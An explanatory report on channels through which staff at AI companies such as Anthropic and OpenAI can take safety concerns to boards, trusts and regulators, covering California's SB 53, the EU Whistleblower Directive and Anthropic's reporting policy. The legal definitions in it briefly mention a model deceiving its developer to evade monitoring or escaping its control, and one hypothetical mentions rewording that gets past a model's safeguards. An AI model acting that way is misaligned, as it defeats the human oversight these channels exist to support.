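# How employees of AI companies can take safety concerns directly to boards and oversight bodies

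## What a reporting channel to the board is

A board-level channel lets employees take concerns to their company's board of directors, a committee of that board or a trust without their managers' approval. Companies listed on US stock exchanges have run such channels for accounting complaints since the early 2000s. More recently, some companies that build advanced AI systems, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have begun to publish how their staff can raise safety concerns.

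Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes that colleagues skipped a safety test that the company's published policy requires before a new model is released, and that the engineer's manager approved the omission. The engineer may be wrong. Another team may have run the test, or a better test may have replaced it. But the manager, who is best placed to explain, made the decision that is in doubt, and the release date is approaching.

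### Where the concern can go

Most of the options are inside the company. The engineer can still start with the manager, and many such worries go no further. The engineer can also go to human resources, the legal department, or the compliance team, which checks that the company follows the law and its own rules. Many companies also have a hotline, a telephone or web service, often run by an outside vendor, that takes reports and can keep the reporter anonymous. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists all of these for reports of misconduct and calls the company's hotline the Integrity Line. Above them are the board and its committees and, at Anthropic, a trust. Anything the engineer tells someone inside the company, including a director, is an internal report.

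An external report goes to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature. OpenAI tells its staff that they may make one at any time without notifying the company first. Its examples of recipients include Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (the US financial markets regulator) and the California Attorney General's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues.

The engineer could also go to the press or the public. The law tends to protect this kind of reporting, called public disclosure, less readily than other kinds. In the European Union, as OpenAI explains to its staff there, whistleblower law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, for instance when an employee has already reported a problem and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limits. In a 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current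 and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for an anonymous route to boards, regulators and independent experts.

### What directors can do, and what they know

A board of directors is the group with final legal authority over a corporation. Shareholders usually elect it. The board appoints the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else, and it can dismiss the chief executive, which no manager can do. It can also block plans that management favors and hire outside lawyers who investigate executives and report only to the directors. A board committee is a small group of directors that the full board has assigned to a particular subject, such as the accounts or safety.

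Trustees hold property for a purpose set out in a trust agreement. If the property is company shares, their power comes from the shares' votes. These trustees cannot order anyone to rerun a test, but they may be able to replace directors who refuse to order it.

A board's powers belong to the directors acting together, so one director who receives the engineer's report cannot stop a release alone. That director can still put the matter on the agenda and question executives about it. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both incorporated in Delaware, where the law also lets a director inspect the company's records for a purpose related to the role.

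Directors must also be free to act on what they learn. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors serve a stated public purpose as well as the stockholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI accepted a narrower rule in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which the state did not object to OpenAI's restructuring. On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's operating company may consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

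Directors can't act on a safety test they never hear about. Outside directors mostly have other jobs. Zico Kolter headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University when he became chair of OpenAI's safety committee, and Vas Narasimhan, whom Anthropic added to its board in 2026, is chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Such directors learn about a model largely from the executives they supervise. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leadership would brief the safety committee on the evaluations for major releases, and that the committee would also have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams.

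Anthropic follows a similar order. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) is a published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Under it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the policy, approve each periodic risk report. They then send the report to the board and the trust, along with their decisions and staff comments. The board and the trust must themselves approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

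If the manager in the example has told the executives that testing is complete, they will tell the directors the same in good faith, and the directors will have no way to notice the error. A board-level channel gives directors information that does not pass through the executives they supervise. Anthropic relies on staff in a related way. It shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and notes that they can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

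### The oversight bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who fills the seven seats on Anthropic's board ahead of the company's stock market listing. Common shareholders elect two directors (chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei). Investors with preferred shares elect one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four. In early October 2026 one of the Trust's seats was vacant, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest in the vote.

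Anthropic describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors in consultation with it, select directors, and advise the board and management. Its newest member in October 2026 was the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Under the RSP, the Trust receives regular briefings on risk and can require an outside review of a risk report. After the listing, it will still elect a majority of the board, but a single share held by the founders' company will carry 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

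At OpenAI, "the board" can mean either of two boards. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. Each has its own board, and some directors sit on both. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board. Kolter chairs it, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined it in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum with California bars the committee's chair from being a director of the operating company, but lets the chair attend all meetings of the operating company's board and see everything that board regularly receives.

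When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five of the company's technical and policy experts. That September, OpenAI made it an independent committee without Altman.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is a group of OpenAI's own leaders, not a board committee. It recommends what safeguards a model needs under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published policy for managing severe risks. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the SSC oversees those decisions. The group still had its advisory role in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. By August OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk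 Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

OpenAI also has an audit committee, the kind of board committee that oversees a company's accounts and, in US listed companies, complaints about them. In the memorandum, OpenAI committed to setting up an Audit & Risk Committee of only independent directors. This committee is part of the operating company's board, so reports of fraud and of unsafe models may go to committees of different boards.

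### Three meanings of "channel to the board"

The phrase covers three arrangements, and the engineer's report would fare differently under each.

One kind of channel is direct access to directors. An engineer writes to a director or asks for a meeting, and the director gets the engineer's own account and can ask the engineer questions. Anthropic provides for this in one situation. When a report concerns the conduct of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), at least one recipient must be a board member.

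Another is a hotline whose reports someone must pass to the directors. A compliance officer or vendor opens each report first, but a rule requires them to forward it, whatever management thinks of it. The wording matters, because a company may only permit them to forward reports that seem to merit it, rather than require them to forward every safety report. At OpenAI, the compliance team may escalate a safety concern to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC "as appropriate". Anthropic commits to promptly notifying the board of a report, but only after it has looked into the report and found it to be correct and to involve a material safety risk.

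In the last arrangement, management writes a periodic summary for the board. Anthropic, for example, gives its board quarterly updates on noncompliance reports, meaning reports that the company has broken its own safety policy, whether or not they turned out to be correct. A summary can show directors a pattern that no single report would reveal, such as four complaints in a year about the same team. It can also reduce the engineer's account to one line about a closed testing question, and the directors couldn't tell from that line whether they should have asked for more. A company can use all three arrangements at once.

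### Seven choices in building a channel

Anyone who sets up a channel has to settle seven matters, and anyone who wants to judge one can ask about the same seven.

1. Who receives the report. It may be a compliance officer, a named executive, an outside vendor or a director. The hard case is a report about the recipient, which is why some companies name more than one. Anthropic's staff can choose between the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO.

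2. What people may report. Some channels take only breaches of law, others also take breaches of the company's own policies, and the broadest take dangers that break no rule at all. The label can decide what happens next. An intentional violation of OpenAI's policies on safe testing counts as misconduct, which the company investigates, while noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework appears among its examples of an AI safety concern, which gets a review that OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation. The skipped test might be either.

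3. How the channel hides the reporter's identity. In a confidential system a few people know the name and keep it to themselves; in an anonymous one nobody does. Some hotlines let investigators exchange messages with a reporter whose name they never learn. No software helps much, though, if only three people knew about the skipped test.

4. Who investigates. The candidates include compliance staff, company lawyers, an outside law firm and the directors themselves. An investigator needs enough technical knowledge to tell whether a substitute test was adequate, and enough distance from the people who approved it to be able to say so. The two qualities do not often come together, since the people who understand the test best tend to work alongside those who ran it.

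5. What reaches the board, and how fast. Directors might see the full report, a summary or merely a count, and they might see it the same day, after an investigation or at the end of the quarter. For a model due out on Friday, a quarterly update comes too late to affect the release.

6. What protects the reporter. Retaliation is harm that an employee suffers for having raised a concern, from dismissal down to quiet exclusion from meetings. A company may forbid it in a policy, promise against it in a contract, or face a statute that forbids it. A report that a statute covers in this way is a protected disclosure. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, which publishes guidance for insiders at AI companies, warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless it explicitly grants one and the employment contract does not disclaim it.

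7. How the company measures use. It can count reports, time its responses, survey staff about whether they would use the channel, and work out the substantiation rate, the share of investigated reports that prove wholly or partly correct. A year with no reports is hard to read. Perhaps nothing went wrong, or perhaps nobody knew where to write. It may also be that employees saw what happened to the last colleague who spoke up and kept quiet, which is known as a chilling effect.

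## What the law requires an AI company's internal channel to do

Companies make most of those seven choices themselves, but two laws settle some of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to run an anonymous channel for reports of catastrophic risk and to share those reports with their directors. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to run a confidential channel for reports of breaches of EU law, but doesn't require them to tell directors about the reports. Since August 2026, those breaches have included violations of the EU's AI Act.

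### Who can use a channel under SB 53, and for what

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, regulates frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward that total, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees their rights, but only the large ones must run an internal channel. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted one publicly known large frontier developer, OpenAI. The number has probably risen since, as training runs have grown.

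The channel must be open to "covered employees", who are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include:

- injury or property loss after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- injury or death after developers lose control of a model;
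- a model's deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

Nobody yet knows how many employees the definition covers. It could include everyone who works on information security, since they protect the model weights, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI expects that a court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

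A covered employee can use the channel to report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act's transparency rules. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own framework also breaks state law. A company also breaks the law if it fails to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

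If an engineer's colleagues skipped a safety test that the framework promised, the engineer can report the omission as a violation without predicting that anyone will die. An engineer who is not a covered employee may not have access to the anonymous channel, but still has some protection under California's older whistleblower law. That law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers any employee who reports lawbreaking to a government agency or to someone at the company with the authority to correct it.

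### What the company must do with a report

Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. To do this for anonymous reports, the company needs a hotline that carries messages both ways.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share them with that person, but the clause does not prohibit it from doing so.

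The Act doesn't specify whether directors must see each report in full or only a summary. It requires a "reasonable" internal process but doesn't define one. A company could put the process under its own lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or under an executive who might be the subject of a report. The Institute for Law & AI warns that either choice could deter people from reporting. The Act also doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report, which is easier when only a few people are allowed to use the channel.

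The quarterly duty also covers only the developer's own officers and directors, which excludes the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, the developer is presumably the operating company, so OpenAI could meet this requirement without reporting to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, although directors who sit on both boards would see the reports.

### The catastrophic-risk threshold

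A catastrophic risk, under SB 53, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property loss. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
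- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

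Suppose a biologist on a company's evaluation team finds, a week before launch, that a new model can guide a novice through the steps that usually stop people from growing and spreading a dangerous virus. The guidance is not public, and rewording the question gets past the model's safeguards. The biologist is a covered employee because their job is to assess this kind of risk. A single release of the virus could kill more than 50 people, the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and the test results are good reason to believe the danger is real. The biologist's report of these findings qualifies, even though nobody has been hurt and the company may not have broken any rule.

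Suppose a colleague on the same team studies conversations with distressed users and concludes that the model's replies will contribute to several hundred suicides over the next year. The expected toll is far above 50, but the deaths would happen one at a time, after separate conversations, so no single incident would reach the threshold. Giving a user harmful advice is also not one of the three kinds of conduct. The colleague's concern would therefore not qualify as a report of catastrophic risk, and the colleague would have to show that the company had broken a law.

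The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the single-incident rule for this reason. It also points out that the definition excludes a cyberattack of any size if a person directs the model to carry it out. It worries that employees who are unsure whether a risk meets the threshold will keep quiet, since nobody can calculate precisely how many people a new kind of risk would harm. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, covers significant harm to even one person.

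### Retaliation, remedies and the Attorney General

A frontier developer of any size may not retaliate against a covered employee for a protected report, or use a policy or contract to prevent one. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the list does not name directors.

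An employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief, but has a retaliation claim only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who honestly reported a worry on thin evidence could therefore have used the channel properly and still have no claim under this part of the Act if the company found out who they were and fired them.

In court, the employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to what the company did. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. The Labor Code also lets the employee ask for a temporary order before the case is decided (FindLaw, 2026). To get one, the employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an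 appeal does not suspend the order.

Lawyers disagree about whether an employee who suffers retaliation can recover damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees, while the Institute for Law & AI expects that damages are available. The Institute's reading seems to fit the Act better, because its remedies add to those available under other laws. But California's older whistleblower law covers only reports of lawbreaking, so the case for damages is weaker when the employee reported a danger that broke no law.

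Employees can bring these lawsuits themselves, according to the National Law Review. The Act's larger penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply to breaches of the transparency rules, and only the Attorney General can seek them. The duty to run a channel is in the Labor Code, and the Institute for Law & AI puts the fine for violating the code's whistleblower protections at up to $10,000, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

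Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the office refers calls to the appropriate government authority. The office may pass employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated summary of them each year. The Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for the office to intervene when a danger involves no violation of the law.

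### The EU Whistleblower Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum requirements for internal reporting channels, which each EU member state must write into its own law, so details differ from country to country. It covers companies with at least 50 workers, regardless of their computing power or revenue, so it reaches many AI companies that SB 53 does not. A company must open its channel to all its workers and may open it to others, such as contractors and former staff.

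If a report arrives on March 1, the company must acknowledge it by March 8. An impartial person or department must follow up on the report and may ask the reporter questions. By June 8 at the latest, three months after the acknowledgement was due, the company must tell the reporter what it has done or plans to do, and why. California's SB 53 requires earlier updates but does not expressly require the company to give its reasons.

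A company can hire an outside firm to run the channel, and reporters who prefer to speak can ask for a meeting. Member states decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports, but confidentiality is mandatory in all of them. Only staff authorized to receive or follow up on a report may learn who made it, unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure for an official investigation or court case. Unless the directors are also authorized, anyone who forwards a report to the board must remove whatever would identify the reporter.

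The Directive protects far more people than SB 53 does. Contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants and former employees can all qualify, as can colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the Directive covers it. In court, an employee has to show only that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds. In California, the employee must first show that the harm was connected to the report.

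Member states must provide full compensation and must penalize companies that retaliate, obstruct reports or reveal a reporter's identity. They must also penalize people who knowingly report false information.

Employees can go straight to a national authority without trying the internal channel, but the conditions for going public are stricter. The law protects a public disclosure if the employee has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and no appropriate action followed within three months, or up to six for an authority in justified cases. An internal report that the company ignored is not enough on its own, although Koivula and Koch suggest otherwise in their guide for people considering a report.

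An employee can also go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent or manifest danger, for example because the damage could be irreversible. An engineer who believed that a company was about to publish the weights of a dangerous model might rely on this, since nobody can recall weights that others have copied. The Directive also lets employees go public if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency.

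### How the Directive came to cover the AI Act

The Directive covers breaches of EU law only in certain fields, and AI was not originally one of them. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, extends the Directive to infringements of the Act. Article 87 took effect with most of the rest of the Act on August 2, 2026. Before then, employees could rely on the Directive only when an AI problem also fell under a field such as product safety, consumer protection or data protection. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's July 2026 amendments postponed several other deadlines but not this one.

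Some of the AI Act's duties do not apply yet, so companies cannot breach them. The main requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

Koivula and Koch give an example of a report that would now qualify: an employee reveals that a general-purpose model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity. They are unsure whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. Writing before August, they also warned that some member states might be slow to adjust their national laws. A company's policy is not itself EU law, so the skipped safety test would count only if skipping it also violated the AI Act or defeated its purpose.

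### The AI Office's reporting tool

Employees can also report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The Commission launched an online tool for this in November 2025 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025). According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the tool accepts reports of harmful practices and other violations of the AI Act from people professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models, or to a provider of AI systems that the office supervises. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous while answering questions through a secure inbox.

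Contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies are among those who can use the European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool, according to Pingen (2026) in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The AI Office aims to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days, decide within 14 whether the matter is within its powers, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A separate form, described in the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, does not accept anonymous complaints.

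Under the Directive, people who report to an EU body qualify for protection on the same conditions as those who report to a national authority. For reports about the AI Act, that protection began in August 2026, about eight months after the tool opened.

### New York, Connecticut and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI, does not require companies to run an internal channel. Legislators removed the original bill's whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes the act as having no whistleblower provisions. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists such protections in the version the governor signed in March 2026, but its entry is brief, and the other two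 accounts are more likely to be right.

Connecticut's ban on retaliation took effect on October 1, 2026. Large frontier developers there have until January 1, 2027 to set up an anonymous channel, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). They will have to give the reporter "reasonable" updates instead of monthly ones, and update officers and directors at least quarterly. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, even less than in California.

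Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois law takes effect on the same day. The law requires an anonymous channel, monthly updates to the reporter and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. Covered employees will also be able to use a state hotline. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes both states' whistleblower provisions as close to California's. California therefore appears to be the only state with such a channel requirement in force in early December 2026. A company that already complies with it should have little to change in January.

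### The legal minimum

The two laws in force require the following of an internal channel.

| | California (SB 53) | European Union (Whistleblower Directive) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that must have one | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Companies with 50 or more workers |
| Who can use it | Covered employees | All workers |
| What it must take | Dangers from catastrophic risk; violations of the Act's transparency rules | Breaches of EU law in the listed fields, and of the AI Act |
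| Reporter's identity | Anonymous reports allowed | Confidential; national law decides on anonymous reports |
| Who handles reports | No rule beyond a "reasonable" process | An impartial person or department |
| First response | No separate deadline | Acknowledgement within seven days |
| Later updates | Every month | Feedback within three months of acknowledgement |
| What directors receive | Disclosures and responses at least every quarter, with an exception for an accused director | Nothing required |

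Neither law gives an employee the right to speak or write to a director. California's SB 53 comes closest, but a report that arrives just after one quarterly update to directors can wait three months for the next. SB 53 also does not require directors to reply to the employee or to delay a release while they look into the report. Neither law requires an outside investigator, and the impartial person who handles reports under the EU law can be a company employee. Companies don't have to publish how many reports they receive, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone uses the channel.

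## How a report travels at Anthropic

Anthropic runs a channel for reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A compliance team sorts each report, an executive investigates it, and the board usually learns of it in a quarterly update.

The RSP, last revised in July 2026, contains the main commitments. The detailed procedure is in a separate document, the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy. Anthropic gave staff the current version in February 2026 and published it on March 24. It does not appear to have published a later version.

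### What counts as noncompliance

The engineer with the skipped safety test has something to report only if the RSP requires that test, and the RSP now requires less testing than it did. The March 2025 version required Anthropic to check regularly whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed and, if so, to run a comprehensive assessment. An engineer whose colleagues skipped that assessment could have cited the specific requirement they had violated.

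The RSP of 2026 works mostly through risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must describe the tests behind its conclusions and give their results, but Anthropic largely chooses which tests to run. The engineer would have a strong case if the report described the skipped test as complete, and a weak one if the report never mentioned it. Anthropic also publishes safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It does not treat these as hard commitments, so missing a goal is not in itself noncompliance, but failing to disclose the miss would be.

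The channel does not cover lawbreaking or misconduct unrelated to the RSP. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) noted that these came under other policies, which Anthropic had not published. One is a broader Safety and Compliance Reporting policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page also mentions a "Whistleblowing and Anti-retaliation Policy", which may be the same document. Neither seems to be public, so outsiders can examine only the part of the system that deals with the RSP.

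Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is separate from the framework the company uses to comply with California's SB 53. A breach of the RSP therefore doesn't automatically violate state law, and an engineer who wants the law's protection needs to check the other framework too.

### From a question to a closed case

Since February 2026, Anthropic employees who aren't sure whether something breaks the RSP have been able to ask informally before filing a report. An engineer, for example, might learn within an hour that another team ran a better test. But an informal question does not count as a report, so Anthropic has no duty to include it in the board's quarterly update. An employee who wants the board to know about a concern has to report it formally.

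The employee can send a report by email or through a hotline. An email usually shows who sent it, while the hotline accepts anonymous reports. According to AIWI, in December 2025 the hotline ran on software from NAVEX, a company that sells compliance tools.

Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team first works out what the report concerns and who should deal with it. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) then investigates, unless the reporter has chosen another senior leader to do so. The RSP requires that the choices include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO.

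Investigators can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter through the hotline, but only if the reporter logs back in to read them. If someone files a short report and never logs in again, the investigator may have too little information to confirm it.

If the investigation confirms the report, the RSP requires Anthropic to take corrective action proportionate to the problem. Either way, Anthropic must document the report and its findings, and the case then closes. The RSP calls for a prompt investigation but sets no deadline, so a model that is about to be released could be on sale before the investigation ends. The RSP also doesn't give the person who made the report a right to take the matter to the directors if they disagree with the outcome.

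### What the board receives

The RSP requires the following, depending on what happens to the employee's concern.

| What has happened | What the board must receive |
|---|---|
| An employee has asked an informal question | Nothing |
| An investigation is still open | A mention in the next quarterly update |
| The investigation did not confirm the report | A mention in the next quarterly update |
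| The investigation confirmed the report but found no material safety risk | A mention in the next quarterly update |
| The investigation confirmed the report and found a material safety risk | Prompt notice |
| The report concerns the RSO's own conduct | The report itself, sent to at least one director |

Because the quarterly update includes unconfirmed reports, an executive cannot keep a complaint from the board by finding it baseless. But the RSP does not specify how much the update must contain, so it could be only a count. A director who wants more can ask for the file, which Anthropic has to keep. If a report qualifies under SB 53, the state law's quarterly duty also applies.

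Prompt notice is harder to obtain because management decides whether a report is correct and whether the risk is material, and the RSP does not define "material". Investigating first makes sense because many reports will rest on a misunderstanding, and directors alerted to each one may stop reading the alerts closely. An investigation also gives the board established facts to act on and spares a colleague who did nothing wrong from being accused in front of the directors.

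Anthropic's threshold is a drawback in urgent cases because directors can do most about a release before it happens, when the facts may still be in dispute. A company could keep that threshold for most reports and still tell one outside director about any open report that concerns a model awaiting release. This would add few alerts, and the director could ask for a delay of a few days while the investigation finished.

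About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept the RSP's main procedural commitments. Such a review could confirm that the quarterly updates went out, but it would not cover whether investigators reached the right conclusions.

### What the Trust receives

The RSP does not require Anthropic to send noncompliance reports, or summaries of them, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's regular briefings cover model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. When Anthropic made these briefings a formal requirement in April 2026, it also gave the Trust a say over who conducts outside reviews, but it did not add employees' reports to the topics the briefings must cover.

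The Trust's shares carry a different right to information. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), trustees receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company. This notice need not include anything employees have told the directors. The cover pages of the share-offering document that Anthropic filed in October 2026 mention no right to see employees' reports.

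When Anthropic announced that former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke had become a trustee, it described the Trust as a body that works to hold the company to its mission. Evidence that the company had broken its safety policy would help trustees do that, as would knowing how the directors they elected had responded. Mowshowitz concludes from the share-offering document that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and the reporting rules fit that description.

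Anthropic may have wanted to limit how many people see sensitive reports, since each additional reader makes it more likely that someone will recognize the reporter. Directors may also tell trustees about a serious case on their own initiative. Neither is a strong reason against giving the Trust the same quarterly update as the board, with identifying details removed.

Employees can also reach the trustees by commenting on a risk report, because the chief executive and the RSO must forward staff comments on each report to the board and the Trust. An engineer's comment that a test was missing might therefore reach the trustees, even though a formal noncompliance report about it would not. But the RSP does not promise commenters anonymity, and the two executives who forward the comments also approved the risk report.

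### How the channel has changed since 2023

Anthropic first promised an anonymous route for reports of noncompliance in 2023, when it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* announced the policy and presented it together with the Trust. In the March 2025 version of the RSP, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy's summary named no other recipient.

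Anthropic made the procedure public in December 2025. AIWI, which had been campaigning since July for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, called Anthropic the first to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. It also said Anthropic was the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own whistleblowing system, although Anthropic had not explained what it would measure.

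Under the December procedure, reports went to the RSO, who was then Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about the RSO went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The February 2026 version let staff report in more ways, choose an investigator and ask questions informally. The RSP now also requires that a board member be among the recipients of any report about the RSO's conduct. The policy's log of later revisions lists no change to these rules.

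The requirement for a board member may change little in practice. Amodei also chairs Anthropic's board, so a report sent to the president in December 2025 already reached a director. Under the RSP, the recipient must be a board member but need not be independent of management, so Amodei would still qualify, as would her brother Dario, the chief executive. Anthropic could fix this by making an outside director the recipient, perhaps one elected by the Trust.

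### The RSO as investigator

The RSO proposes changes to the RSP, approves decisions to develop or release models, oversees how the company carries out the policy, and settles questions about what it means. By default, the RSO also investigates reports that someone has broken the policy.

If the engineer is right about the skipped test, the RSO may have approved the release based on false information. To confirm the report, the RSO would have to admit that the approval was a mistake. The RSO could also conclude in good faith that nobody broke the policy because it never required that test. An outsider might read the policy differently, but the RSO has the authority to interpret it.

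If Kaplan still holds the post, his position as a co-founder makes the problem worse. Once Anthropic's shares are listed, he and the other co-founders will together control most stockholder votes, and staff who help with an investigation might hesitate to contradict one of them.

Still, the RSO is probably the fastest investigator. The RSO knows what the test was for, can judge whether a substitute was adequate, and can get the records without explaining the technology to anyone. The RSO also approves releases and so can hold one back, while a compliance officer would have to persuade someone else to do it. Two days before a launch, an honest RSO may be more useful to the engineer than an independent investigator who needs three weeks to understand the question.

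Being able to name another senior leader helps when the engineer doubts the RSO. But the engineer has to know which leaders had no part in the decision, and the one they choose may depend on the RSO's staff for technical advice. That leader also probably answers to the chief executive, who approves risk reports too.

An engineer who thinks the RSO acted wrongly should write that in the report. The requirement to involve a board member applies when a report "concerns the conduct of the RSO", and the RSP does not specify who decides whether it does. A report that mentions only a missing test might go to the RSO as a routine matter, even if the RSO approved skipping the test.

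### Leaving out technical details

Anthropic tells staff to leave technical details out of their reports, for sensible reasons. A report about a biological weapons test could contain information the company is trying to keep from spreading, and an outside vendor may store what people type into the hotline. Details can also reveal who the reporter is.

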